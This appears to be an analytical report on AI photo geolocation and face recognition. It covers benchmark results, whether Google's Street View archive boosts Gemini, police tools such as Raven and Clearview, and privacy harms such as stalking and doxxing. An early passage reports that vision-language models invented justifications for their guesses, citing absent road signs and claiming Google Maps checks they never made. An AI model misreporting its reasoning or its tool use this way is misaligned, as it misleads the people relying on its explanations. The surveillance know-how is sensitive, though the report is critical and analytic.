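A general vision-language model can geolocate a photo without a special collection of location-tagged photos. Its training data contains many facts about which countries use which alphabets, road signs and utility poles, and the model can combine these facts with details in the photo. Human experts work in a similar way. In the Georgia Tech lecture slides *Geolocation*, Radu Casapu, the 2025 GeoGuessr world champion, explains how he recognised a road in Malaysia. A black number plate with white text narrowed the options to Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore. A sign in English and Arabic favoured Malaysia, as did the round concrete electricity poles, and the coconut palms suggested a coastal area.

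*GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) collected 800 such explanations from Casapu and two other experts. The experts cited infrastructure such as poles and bollards most often, followed by vegetation and architecture. They named the right country for 90% to 97% of scenes, and the best general models managed about 90%. Some of the experts' clues, such as the camera car at the bottom of the picture, exist only in Street View, so scores from the game may overstate how well people or models would do on a private snapshot.

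The models' explanations were much worse than their guesses. Talreja and colleagues found that models tended to start from a conclusion and then justify it, sometimes by citing road signs that were not in the picture. Some models wrote that they had checked Google Maps, although they had no access to it. A plausible explanation that mentions poles and plants is therefore poor evidence that a model inferred the location from them. The model may have recognised the street from its training data and produced the reasons afterwards.

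Search tools let a model look up what it has not memorised. In *SpotAgent*, Jia, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave a small model web search, a map service that converts place names into coordinates, and a way to zoom in. One test photo showed football fans who had run onto a pitch. The model zoomed in on an amber-and-black striped kit, searched the web and identified a 2007 match between Wrexham and Boston United, which led it to the stadium. On street photos with readable shop signs, the tools raised the share of photos the model placed within 1 km of their true location from 9.2% to 19.7%.

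### How far the scores have risen

IM2GPS3k and YFCC4k are two standard test sets of photos that people posted online. The table gives the percentage of photos that each system placed within each distance of their true location. *GeoMetric* (Cui, Shi and colleagues, 2026) finds similar pictures among 4.1 million stored photos and has a general model choose between their locations. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a small open-weight general model. Jia and colleagues tested it without tools and also used it as the basis for SpotAgent.

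| System | IM2GPS3k: 1 km | 25 km | 750 km | YFCC4k: 1 km | 25 km | 750 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaNet (2016) | 8.5 | 24.8 | 48.4 | 5.6 | 14.3 | 36.4 |
| PIGEOTTO (2023) | 11.3 | 36.7 | 72.4 | 10.4 | 23.7 | 62.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no tools | 4.0 | 25.5 | 64.3 | 1.9 | 13.0 | 40.3 |
| SpotAgent (2026) | 14.1 | 40.4 | 73.4 | 7.3 | 21.5 | 55.0 |
| GeoMetric (2026) | 17.1 | 41.7 | 73.7 | 27.3 | 38.6 | 67.2 |

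Even without tools or special training, the small general model beat PlaNet at finding the country on both test sets, but it was far behind at finding the street. Its score depends on how the request is worded, though, and another team measured 8.6% within 1 km on IM2GPS3k. Cui and colleagues found the same pattern when they removed GeoMetric's stored photos. The general model then did as well as photo matching at 750 km, but only about half as well at 1 km.

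Scores on these test sets also depend on which places the training photos cover. Haas and colleagues checked five test sets against the Flickr collection they had trained PIGEOTTO on. In four of them, including IM2GPS3k and YFCC4k, between 58% and 77% of the test locations were within 100 metres of a training photo. In the fifth, which consists of Street View images, only 8% were, and PIGEOTTO's recall at 1 km was 0.7%. Rural roads with few clues probably explain part of that drop. GeoMetric's stored photos come from the same Flickr collection, so its score of 27.3% on YFCC4k may be a poor guide to how well it locates photos of places that few people photograph.

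Larger general models have been tested mostly on other photos. *LocationAgent* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used 300 newly collected pictures from China, partly because older test photos may have ended up in models' training data. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each placed 8% to 9% of the pictures within 1 km of the right location and about 40% within 25 km. GeoCLIP, a specialist system, placed 7% within 1 km and 16% within 25 km. Both general models date from 2025, so current ones may well do better. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 such models and found that their accuracy varied with the kind of photo and was poor on generic street scenes.

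Li and colleagues then built an agent that could search for text and for matching images, and it placed 52% of the same pictures within 1 km of where they were taken. It placed only 2% that closely without its search tools, 21% when only image search was removed, and 36% when only text search was removed. The agent's advantage at street level thus came mostly from data that it accessed at run time. It would probably do worse on private snapshots, because the test photos came from a website where players solve location puzzles with the help of web search, and the researchers kept only those that people had solved.

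### Raven and the limits of coverage

*AI Company Lets Cops Pinpoint Specific Houses* (Cox, October 2026) describes a police tool that can match a photo of a room to a particular home. Graylark Technologies makes the tool, Raven, which it used to call GeoSpy. The Los Angeles Police Department and the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office have bought access. Cox reports that Raven is clearly drawing on data from sites such as Zillow, which lists homes for sale, and Airbnb, which lists short-term rentals.

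TechSpot's *Police are using AI to locate homes from a single interior photo* (2026) describes a demonstration in which Graylark's chief executive, Daniel Heinen, searched a region using only a photo of a washing machine and dryer. Raven's results included text from listings on Airbnb and Vrbo, another rental site. The tool can match distinctive details in different photos of the same property, so it does not need an identical picture. However, it appears to work only for certain properties.

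Such a tool can only find homes that are in its collection:

share of homes found = share of homes in the collection × share of those that the tool matches correctly

If the collection of listings covers 5% of the homes in a city and the tool matches 60% of those correctly, it finds 3% of all homes. A model that matches 90% correctly would raise this to 4.5%, while doubling the coverage would raise it to 6%. Even a perfect model could not exceed 5% without more listings, since reasoning from clues helps little indoors, where the same washing machine may be sold across a whole country. A larger collection contains more rooms that look alike, so wrong matches would cancel some of the gain from extra coverage. Searching one region at a time reduces that problem.

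Anyone can view the listings, so they are not strictly exclusive data, but the sites may hold more than an outsider can collect, such as photos from deleted listings. Zillow told reporters that its terms forbid scraping (copying pages automatically). Airbnb said it tries to limit automated collection and was reviewing the case.

Graylark trained the original GeoSpy on millions of images from around the world. The quoted listings suggest that Raven looks up stored or live pages at run time, though Graylark may also have trained a model on them. Neither report establishes how Graylark obtained the data, how many homes it covers or how often Raven picks the wrong one. A false match could send police to the wrong home. Heinen describes a result as a lead for investigators to verify.

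### Harms and legitimate uses

Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* (February 2026), a report from a project funded by the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that removing GPS data from a photo no longer hides where it was taken. Most people do not know this. The report warns of covert surveillance, discriminatory policing, threats aimed at women, and doxxing, which means publishing someone's private details, such as a home address. People may also become less willing to speak out or protest if a photo can reveal where they were. Social media companies could make money from locations that users never chose to share.

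Some of these harms need only a rough location. A guess within 25 km can reveal that someone is away from home or has fled to another city, and general models can already provide that for many photos. Finding a stranger's front door is harder, but a stalker who already knows the neighbourhood has far fewer streets to check. According to TechSpot, when GeoSpy was open to the public, some people on Graylark's chat server asked for help stalking women, and Graylark then restricted the tool to businesses and governments. *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo et al., 2026) found that reasoning models often rely on privacy-related clues and have no built-in mechanism to avoid them.

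Journalists and human-rights investigators use geolocation to check whether a photo shows what its source claims. The practice is older than computers. The explorer Frederick Cook claimed to have climbed Denali, North America's highest mountain, in 1906 and offered a photo of the summit as proof. Half a century later, investigators traced the photo to a small rock pinnacle about 19 miles away. Rescuers can also use geolocation to locate photos posted during a disaster, when even an approximate position may help. Heinen presents Raven as a way to find trafficking victims from photos of the rooms where their abusers hold them.

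Journalists and police can make little use of a location unless someone can check it, so the invented explanations that Talreja and colleagues found are a serious weakness. Better explanations would help people verify where a photo was taken, but they would also help people hide it by showing which details to crop out before posting. Haas and colleagues published PIGEON's code but withheld its weights to limit misuse.

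## Does owning street imagery make a developer's models better at finding places?

Google owns the 280 billion images in Street View but has not said whether it trained Gemini on them, so outsiders can only look for signs of the archive's influence in how well Google's models find places. Street imagery is still the best test case for the claim that exclusive data produces dangerous abilities, because researchers have tested dozens of models from many developers on both street imagery and ordinary photos.

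### What the hypothesis predicts

A high Gemini score on street photos would prove little, since any strong general model finds places fairly well. If Street View made the difference, Google's models should lead on street photos by more than they lead elsewhere. A ratio of ratios measures this:

relative street advantage = (G_street / R_street) ÷ (G_other / R_other)

G is the share of photos that a Google model locates to within a given distance of where they were taken, and R is the same share for a rival model. A value of 1 means the Google model does no better against the rival on street photos than on other photos. A value well above 1 fits the hypothesis that owning street imagery makes a developer's models better at finding places.

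Small Google models should have the advantage too. A small model stores fewer facts than a large one, but one trained on the archive would still recognize streets missing from the training data of a rival's small model. The lead should also be larger when accuracy is measured at short distances, because PIGEON's stored photos helped it find the street but hardly helped it find the region. The lead should be largest on streets that few people photograph, where public pictures are a poor substitute for the archive.

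If general progress explains the ability instead, scores on street photos should follow a model's overall strength, whoever owns the photographs.

### Gemini's relative strength on street photos

*Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (August 2025) is the broadest comparison, covering 25 models. Grainge and colleagues used four sets of photos. GPTGeoChat resembles what people post on social media, and about 85% of its images contain text. IM2GPS and IM2GPS3k come from Flickr. The fourth set is a random sample of 500 street photos from OpenStreetView-5M, which covers 225 countries and territories.

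Gemini 1.5 8B, a small Google model, placed 22% of the social-media-like photos within 1 km, while OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini placed 46%. On street photos the order reversed, with Gemini placing 5.0% within 100 km and GPT-4o mini 1.2%. Gemini's relative street advantage is therefore (5.0 / 1.2) ÷ (22 / 46), or about 8.7. GPT-4o mini also did about twice as well as Gemini on both Flickr sets, so the reversal does not depend only on the social-media-like photos.

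The table repeats the calculation for other pairs of models.

| Google model | Rival | Social photos within 1 km (%) | Street photos within 100 km (%) | Relative street advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 8B | GPT-4o mini | 22 vs 46 | 5.0 vs 1.2 | 8.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | GPT-4o mini | 46 vs 46 | 7.8 vs 1.2 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 mini | 36 vs 52 | 9.4 vs 4.6 | 3.0 |
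| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 vs 60 | 9.6 vs 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | 50 vs 57 | 9.6 vs 6.2 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | 50 vs 61 | 9.6 vs 11.6 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | 42 vs 57 | 4.4 vs 6.2 | 1.0 |

The advantage is large among small models and disappears in the last two rows. GPT-4.1 scored highest on all four sets, including the street photos, so Google did not have the best model even where owning street imagery should help most. The company averages are more favourable to the hypothesis, because the companies' ranking on street photos is the reverse of their ranking on social photos. The five Gemini models averaged 39% on social photos and 7.2% on street photos, OpenAI's eight models averaged 46% and 4.4%, and Anthropic's four averaged 55% and 2.3%.

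These ratios are less reliable than they look, partly because the counts behind them are small. With 500 street photos, 5.0% is 25 photos and 1.2% is six. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-4.1's 58 photos and Gemini 1.5 Pro's 48 easily could be. The social set has 1,000 photos, yet every score on it is a whole percentage, which suggests that Grainge and colleagues used only about 100 of them.

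Refusals are a bigger problem. Across the four sets, GPT-4o mini failed to give a usable answer 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 1.4% for Gemini 1.5 8B. If GPT-4o mini failed equally often on every set, correcting for this raises its street score only from 1.2% to 1.5%. But Grainge and colleagues report only the average. If all the failures were on street photos, GPT-4o mini answered just 13% of those photos and got about 9% of its answers right, which would be better than Gemini. That case is extreme, but it shows that the figure of 8.7 could be much too high. The ratio of 3.0 in the third row of the table is better evidence, because Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini answered almost every time.

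The two columns also use different distance limits. A guess within 1 km usually requires a model to recognise a landmark or read a sign, while a guess within 100 km requires only the right region. Some of Gemini's apparent strength on street photos may be skill at rough guesses. The 100 km limit also makes this a poor test of the hypothesis, which predicts the greatest benefit at the scale of a street.

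A second study supports the pattern among small models but finds a much weaker effect. For *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*, Jay, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) downloaded 1,602 Street View images taken near cities in 88 countries and gave each model one image at a time. The table shows how far the models' guesses were from the true locations.

| Model | Median error (km) | Right country (%) | Right city (%) |
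|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 183 | 84.5 | 14.2 |
| GPT-4o | 216 | 82.6 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 287 | 81.5 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 305 | 80.2 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 381 | 73.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 382 | 70.5 | 10.2 |

OpenAI's larger models beat all of Google's on photographs from Google's own archive. But the median error of Google's small model was only 6% greater than Gemini 1.5 Pro's, whereas GPT-4o mini's was 76% greater than GPT-4o's. The small Gemini named the right country more often than GPT-4o mini did, but the two named the right city equally often. If the small Gemini had memorised streets, its advantage should have been in naming the city rather than the country.

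*GeoGuessBench*, a small, anonymous website test of 15 models, found a similarly narrow gap in a later generation of models. On Street View scenes shown in four views, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 4,757 points out of 5,000, 14 fewer than Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI's older o3 was within about 100 points of both. The site leaves failed answers out of its averages, so its exact rankings deserve little weight.

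Training on Street View is one possible reason Google's small models perform so well. Google may also have trained them to imitate its larger models, which would pass on geographic knowledge from any source. "Small" is only a product label, and OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o mini, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the two small models are comparable in size.

### Meta's street photos

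Meta also has street photos, through its service Mapillary, where people upload pictures of streets. OpenStreetView-5M probably consists of Mapillary photos, although Grainge and colleagues do not name its source. If it does, their street test favoured Meta in the way that a Street View test might favour Google.

Meta's models did badly anyway. Llama 3.2 11B placed none of the 500 street photos within 100 km, and the 90-billion-parameter version placed eight. The larger model's scores are hard to trust, because it placed 14.8% of one Flickr set within 1 km but none of the social photos. That looks more like a fault in the format of its answers than an inability to find places. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Places*, also tested three Llama models, partly on 6,152 street photos from Mapillary and a similar service, KartaView. Across all their photos, closed models generally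 reasoned better than open ones, which include every Llama model.

Owning street photos therefore helps a developer's models only if the developer trains on them, and there is no evidence that Meta trained Llama on Mapillary. The comparison with Google is also imperfect because rival developers can collect Mapillary's photos too. Researchers had already gathered about ten million images from Mapillary and KartaView to build the collection that Li, Yu and colleagues sampled.

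### Street tests of newer models

*GeoAgent* (Mukherjee, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most striking result in Google's favour. It tested six models at 1,200 Street View locations across 100 cities, letting each model turn or move up to eight times before guessing where it was. Gemini 3.0 Flash had a median error of 5.0 km, compared with 182.3 km for GPT-5 Mini, which came second.

Most of that gap comes from how the test works. The models named a place, and a Google service converted the name into coordinates. Every test location was within two miles of its city's recorded coordinates, so a model that named the right city was usually a few kilometres off. Gemini named the right city in 50.1% of cases, just enough for its median error to come from a correct answer. GPT-5 Mini did so in 34.5%, so its median error came from a wrong answer. When Gemini got four fixed views and could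 not move, it named 39.5% of the cities correctly and its median error rose to 118.5 km.

Gemini's lead in naming cities, 50.1% to 34.5%, is still substantial, and the hypothesis predicts a larger effect for cities than for countries. GPT-5 Mini was better at naming countries, by 81.2% to 69.8%, and had a lower mean error. Gemini thus identified more cities but also made more large errors, as a model might if it had memorised particular places without being better at reading clues.

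Mukherjee and colleagues also grouped the cities by how many visitors they get. Street View covers every location in the test, so a model that had learned the archive should do comparatively well in the cities that tourists rarely photograph. With four fixed views, Gemini's average accuracy was 4.6 percentage points below GPT-5 Mini's in the most visited cities and 8.2 points below it in the least visited. The margins of error are too wide to rule out a modest effect, but there is no sign that Gemini does comparatively better in the least visited cities.

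*GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on an offline copy of parts of Street View. In the coordinate task, a model could turn, zoom and move for up to 40 steps and then had to state its starting point. The task used 42 rounds from the GeoGuessr World Cup finals and 80 locations that the researchers picked. Claude Opus 4.8 came first on both sets, averaging 4,352 points on the World Cup rounds and 4,550 on the researchers' locations. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged only 594 and 1,125.

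Much of the spread between models' averages comes from failures to answer, so those averages are weaker evidence against the hypothesis than they seem. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored zero in 99 of its 122 attempts, and in 97 of those it used all 40 steps and gave no answer when asked for one. The table shows the results for the 80 locations the team picked. The last column converts the average score on answered locations into a distance.

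| Model | Average score, all locations | Zero scores (of 80) | Average score when it answered | Equivalent error (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4,550 | 2 | 4,666 | 103 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4,221 | 0 | 4,221 | 253 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,468 | 18 | 4,475 | 166 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,164 | 29 | 4,963 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2,493 | 39 | 4,865 | 41 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2,184 | 44 | 4,853 | 44 |
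| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,125 | 62 | 4,999 | 0.2 |

Among all 23 models, Google's three rank first, third and fourth on the locations they answered. This is consistent with the precise knowledge that the hypothesis predicts, but the comparison is badly skewed because each model answered a different set of locations. A model that answers only after finding a street sign will look almost perfect. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 37 steps on average, far more than it should have needed if it recognised streets on sight, which suggests a long search for evidence.

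The test's set-up also changed Google's scores more than any plausible difference in training data could. When Mao and colleagues stopped Gemini 3.5 Flash from moving, its average score on the 80 locations rose from 2,184 to 4,019, largely because it ran out of steps less often. In a separate experiment, Gemini 3 Flash scored about 4,700 when they gave it a second model to control the camera.

Claude Fable 5 provides the clearest evidence that a developer doesn't need its own archive of street photos. Anthropic has no known archive, yet Fable 5's median score on the 80 locations was 4,994, even with its 29 failures counted as zeros. This means it came within 2 km in about half of the locations. Fable 5 could move through the images to read signs, which is impossible with a stranger's snapshot, but Claude Opus 4.8 still scored 4,556 on the same locations when it could only turn and zoom.

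### Tests on ordinary photos

Tests on photos from outside Street View are also needed to show whether Google's lead is specific to street imagery. Bellingcat's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* used 20 unpublished holiday photos from the investigative group's staff, who graded each answer from 0 to 10. Google AI Mode, a search product built on a version of Gemini 2.5, came first. It was the only system to recognise the beach at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, where a Ferris wheel stands behind the dunes. Most older models had named the right country but not the town, and several chose Scheveningen, which has a Ferris wheel on its pier.

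AI Mode can search the web while it answers, so its win is weak evidence about what Gemini learned in training. AI Mode also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, another Google product that searches the web. Both use the same generation of model, which suggests that the tools and instructions given to a model also affect its accuracy. Search can also make a model less accurate. When Jay and colleagues gave GPT-4o the top ten results from Google Lens, a reverse image search tool, its median error rose from 197 km to 368 km, perhaps because most of the results were irrelevant.

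A Google win on holiday photos does not support the street-imagery hypothesis, because Google could lead on every kind of photo, and its relative street advantage would then be close to 1. Bellingcat used only 20 photos, which is too few to distinguish systems of similar quality.

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026). In September, the researchers gave Claude and several open-weight models 6,000 Flickr photos from around the world, without search or any other tool. They had removed pictures nobody could locate, such as extreme close-ups.

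| Model | Developer | Median error (km) | Within 1 km (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 37.0 | 23.7 |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 47.2 | 23.1 |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 181 | 18.0 |
| Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 384 | 9.9 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 385 | 16.7 |

Anthropic attributes the jump from Opus to Mythos to better knowledge of the world and better vision. One example picture showed a pub called the Stag's Head. Mythos 5 used other details in the picture to place it in Cape Town. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 focused on a better-known pub of the same name in New Zealand, and then Sonnet 5 guessed Wellington and Opus 5 guessed Melbourne.

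For comparison, top GeoGuessr players have a median error of 151 km. Anthropic concludes that the best models are approaching superhuman ability on outdoor photos, but the players had a different task. They saw Street View scenes, which often lack landmarks, and could look around and move. Flickr photos are more varied and show many places that people choose to photograph. Nobody can say how far ahead the models are without human scores on the same 6,000 photos.

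The Flickr collection has been public for years, so the models could have trained on the test photos. Anthropic therefore repeated the test with photos from after the models' training data ended and got a similar distribution of results. The models must have learned something that carries over to new photos, which could be skill at reading clues or familiarity with the places shown.

The choice of measure matters because two models can be equally good at finding the region where a photo was taken but differ widely at finding the street. Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 have almost identical median errors, but Kimi placed 1.7 times as many photos within 1 km. It came close to Opus 5 at that distance even though its median error was twice Opus 5's. Neither Anthropic nor Moonshot has a known archive of street photos, and differences in model size or public training data could explain the gap. A similar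 lead at 1 km for a Google model would not by itself prove that Street View was the cause.

The test has two serious gaps for this question. It includes no Google or OpenAI model, according to the legend of the accompanying chart, Anthropic's *YFCC100M Photo Geolocation*. Flickr photos also cluster in places that public collections already cover, while Street View would be especially valuable for the residential roads between them. The results show that a developer can reach high accuracy on ordinary photos without owning a street archive, but they don't show whether Google could do even better on a photo from an unremarkable street.

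### Is Street View a fair test of the company that owns it?

Several of these studies tested Google's models on Google's own photographs. Jay and colleagues argue that this is a fair test because Street View contains billions of images, so a model has almost certainly not seen a particular view before. That is reasonable for a developer that picked up a few Street View images from web pages, but if Google trained on the archive in bulk, its models could have seen a large share of the test images. They could also recognise a place without having seen the exact view, because the next picture along the road shows the same shopfronts from a few metres away.

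A model can also learn the format of Street View images, such as the camera height, lens type and glimpses of the camera car. This would help it score well on Street View images but not help it locate phone photos.

Other companies may have trained on some Street View images too, since outsiders can obtain them. The images for PIGEON came from a game, and Jay and colleagues and Mukherjee and colleagues got theirs through Google's service for software developers. If other companies' models were trained on similar images, comparing developers' models would understate how much the archive contributes.

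The fairest test would use new snapshots from ordinary phones, because those are what a stalker would have. Some should come from streets that Street View covers and others from nearby streets that it doesn't. If the archive helps, Google's lead over its rivals should be larger on the covered streets. Comparing whole countries would be less informative. Street View has little imagery of mainland China or of large parts of Russia and Africa, but those places also differ from well-covered ones in how much public data there is about them.

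Two existing benchmarks come close to this design. Besides their street photos, Li, Yu and colleagues used 2,929 photos of restaurants, hotels, parks and other places in the United States that people had uploaded to Google Maps. They also used 220 photos from their own private collection. If Google's models led on the Maps photos but not on the private ones, that would suggest they had trained on the test images or similar ones. But 220 photos are enough to detect only a large difference, since a score of 20% would have a margin of error of about five points either way.

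Epoch AI's *GeoBench* describes a test with five sets of photos. One set contains user-uploaded pictures, and the others show street scenes, including separate urban and rural sets. It scores all five in the same way, which would avoid the mixed distances in the Grainge comparison. But this test is also small. Most models were tested on about 100 images from the main set, and some expensive ones on as few as 20. With 20 images, one guess on the wrong continent can lower a model's average by nearly 250 points, more than twice the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and o3 on GeoGuessBench. The relative street advantage combines four such averages, so its error would be even larger.

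### The missing experiment

The comparison supports only the narrow claim that Google's small models of 2024 and 2025 did better on street photos than their results on other photos would predict. Google's larger models from those years had little or no such advantage over OpenAI's best models. By 2026, models from Anthropic, which has no known archive of street imagery, matched or beat Google's on most Street View measures. The best evidence for a continuing advantage is Gemini 3.0 Flash's lead in naming cities, but Mukherjee and colleagues compared it with only five other models and used no ordinary photos.

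Even a clear and lasting lead for Google's models would not show that Street View caused it, because they also differ from their rivals in size, in the rest of their image data, and in how readily they refuse or keep searching. To isolate Street View's effect, someone would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the archive and one without it, and test both on new snapshots. No public experiment has removed street imagery from a leading model in this way, and only Google could run one with the full archive.

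Outside researchers could run a smaller experiment by training an open model on Mapillary's photos. They could measure how the share of photos it places within 1 km rises as they add pictures of a city to the training data, and whether it also gets better at placing phone snapshots from the same streets. The result would show how much imagery a developer needs before its model starts to recognise ordinary streets, though not what Google put into Gemini.

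## What can a model learn about people from large collections of photos, video and voices?

Only Google could measure what Street View adds to Gemini, but Facebook in 2014 and Google in 2015 published comparable experiments on faces. Each company trained face-recognition networks on larger and smaller collections of photos and reported how the scores changed. The results help to separate two uses of a photo collection, which can train a network to compare faces and can also serve as the list of known people that a program searches when given a new face.

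### How a program recognises a face

A face-recognition network turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers, called an embedding. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network until pictures of the same person get similar numbers and pictures of different people get dissimilar ones. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, describe Google's version, which uses 128 numbers. They trained it on sets of three pictures: a first picture a, another picture p of the same person, and a picture n of someone else. The network should satisfy this condition:

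‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + 0.2 < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²

Here f(a) is the embedding of picture a, and each side contains the squared distance between two embeddings, which can range from 0 to 4. Suppose the squared distance is 0.9 between two photos of Maria and 1.0 between the first of them and a photo of her neighbour. The neighbour's photo is farther away, but by less than the required margin of 0.2, so the algorithm adjusts the network.

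To tell whether two photos show the same person, a program converts each face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and checks whether the distance between the two embeddings is below a threshold. To identify a stranger, it searches a database of embeddings labeled with names and returns the closest match.

The network can compare the faces of people who were not in its training data. Training it requires many photos sorted by person, but no names. To find someone, the program needs a database entry with their name and at least one photo, and deleting that entry makes them unfindable. So the network learns to compare faces in training, but naming a stranger usually depends on data that the program accesses at run time.

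As with the room photos that Raven searches, a larger database also contains more lookalikes:

expected false matches = faces in the database × false-match rate

Schroff and colleagues compared their networks at a false-match rate of about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a search of one million faces would return about 1,000 wrong people, and a search of ten billion would return about ten million. A huge database is therefore useful only with a much more accurate network, or to someone who can sort through the closest candidates. The hard part of building one is getting the photos and the names. Each FaceNet embedding fits into 128 bytes, so ten billion would take up about 1.3 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

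### What Facebook and Google gained from their photos

*DeepFace* (Taigman, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes a Facebook network trained on 4.4 million labelled faces of 4,030 people in photos from Facebook. Each person appeared in 800 to 1,200 pictures, enough to show the same face in many kinds of light and at several ages. The researchers tested the network on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard set of 6,000 pairs of photos, half of which show the same person. Their best combination of networks was right 97.35% of the time, while people scored 97.53% on the same cropped photos. The researchers checked names to make sure that nobody in the training data was also in the test.

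They also tried smaller collections and shallower networks. The table shows how often each version misidentified people in newer photos of the people it had trained on.

| Training photos | Network | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | Full | 8.7 |
| Half | Full | 10.9 |
| A fifth | Full | 15.1 |
| A tenth | Full | 20.7 |
| All | Three layers removed | 13.5 |

Removing nine tenths of the photos hurt performance more than removing three layers. But the test used people who were also in the training photos, so part of the drop may have come from the network having learned those particular faces less well. DeepFace's success also depended on a program that rotates each face to look straight at the camera before it goes into the network. Without any such alignment, a single network's accuracy on LFW was only 87.9%.

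Google's collection was far larger. Schroff and colleagues trained FaceNet on 100 to 200 million faces of about 8 million people in most experiments. They don't name the source of the photos, but they describe a test set of three personal photo collections as similar to the training set. FaceNet scored 99.63% on LFW. In a separate experiment, they trained a smaller network on different numbers of photos and measured how many pairs of photos of the same person it accepted as matches.

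| Training photos | Matching pairs accepted (%) |
|---|---|
| 2.6 million | 76.3 |
| 26 million | 85.1 |
| 52 million | 85.1 |
| 260 million | 86.2 |

The first tenfold increase in photos added 8.8 points, and the second added only 1.1. Computing power made a bigger difference over the range tested. On a related test, a tiny network accepted 51.9% of matching pairs, while one that used about eleven times as much computation per picture accepted 82.4%. The best large network accepted 89.4%. Schroff and colleagues caution that a larger network might have gained more from the extra photos. Still, a rival with tens of millions of suitable photos could have come close to Google's result.

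Rivals caught up, and a developer no longer needs a social network's archive to build a program that compares faces well. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, report 99.83% accuracy on the LFW face-matching test for a network trained on MS-Celeb, a research collection of celebrity photos. A network of the same design trained on synthetic faces scored 98.27%. The gap was larger on harder tests. With photos taken 30 years apart, the network trained on synthetic faces scored 90.4%, compared with 98.3% for the one trained on real faces.

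For a time, the companies' own decisions limited how people could use face recognition. In 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said that the company had built the technology but withheld it because people could misuse it. FaceNet shows that Google kept working on it. One use in the paper is grouping a person's own photos by who is in them, which is much less dangerous than searching for strangers. In November 2021 Facebook shut down the system that recognised people in its users' photos and said it would delete more than a billion people's face templates. Meta has since brought face recognition back for narrower purposes, such as catching scam adverts that use celebrities' faces.

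### How Clearview built its own collection

Clearview AI, a New York company that sells face searches mainly to police, copied photos from social networks it did not own. According to BuzzFeed News, it claimed to have more than 3 billion images, scraped without permission from sites such as Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn. Hot Air's *Cleaview AI has new tools to identify you in photos* (2021), citing an interview in WIRED, reports that the figure was over 10 billion by October 2021. Vlačihová's Czech article on Clearview and a similar service, PimEyes, is titled *60 miliard tváří* ("60 billion faces").

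Hoan Ton-That, then Clearview's chief executive, told WIRED that the larger pool of photos made a match more likely and the tool more accurate. A match is more likely because a search can only find people who are in the pool. The gain in accuracy is less certain, because a larger pool also contains more lookalikes, though extra photos of the same person at different ages and angles would help. Gaps in coverage mattered early on. BuzzFeed News quotes a man named Williams who tried Clearview with his own photos and got no matches.

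Clearview's legal troubles show how much it depends on its database. In October 2026 it was contesting a fine from the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator. It argued that its technology does not monitor people's behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). Clearview would still have the network that compares faces after such an order, but anyone can train a good one, so it would have little to sell without its stored faces.

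Clearview's customers include several US agencies. Kimery (2026) found in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* that the Bureau of Indian Affairs was using Clearview months before the bureau announced that it wanted six accounts for missing-person investigations. Immigration and Customs Enforcement also pays for Clearview, according to Cushing and Masnick's *clearview*, a collection of posts about the company. Lacsina reports in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* that Clearview is testing a tool that starts from a face match and looks for possible addresses, employers, aliases, associates and social accounts, which can help a user find that person.

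The public has been able to run a similar search on PimEyes since at least 2023. Allyn (2023) uploaded a photo of himself, and the site returned other pictures of him, including some he had not known were online.

Faces that people show publicly are not exclusive data, even if one company hosts them. But a scraper cannot copy the photos that users of a social network share only with friends, or the network's reliable links between those photos and named accounts. These would add little for anyone with a public profile, and would matter most for people who keep their profiles private, who may include people hiding from a stalker.

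### Did Seedance get a voice from a face?

Clearview finds a person by searching stored photos. A case from February 2026 suggests that a generative model's weights can also contain details about a person. Pan Tianhong, founder of Mediastorm, a Chinese video channel with tens of millions of followers, published a review of ByteDance's video generator Seedance 2.0 two days after it opened for testing. When he gave it one photo of himself, it produced a video of him speaking in what he recognised as his own voice.

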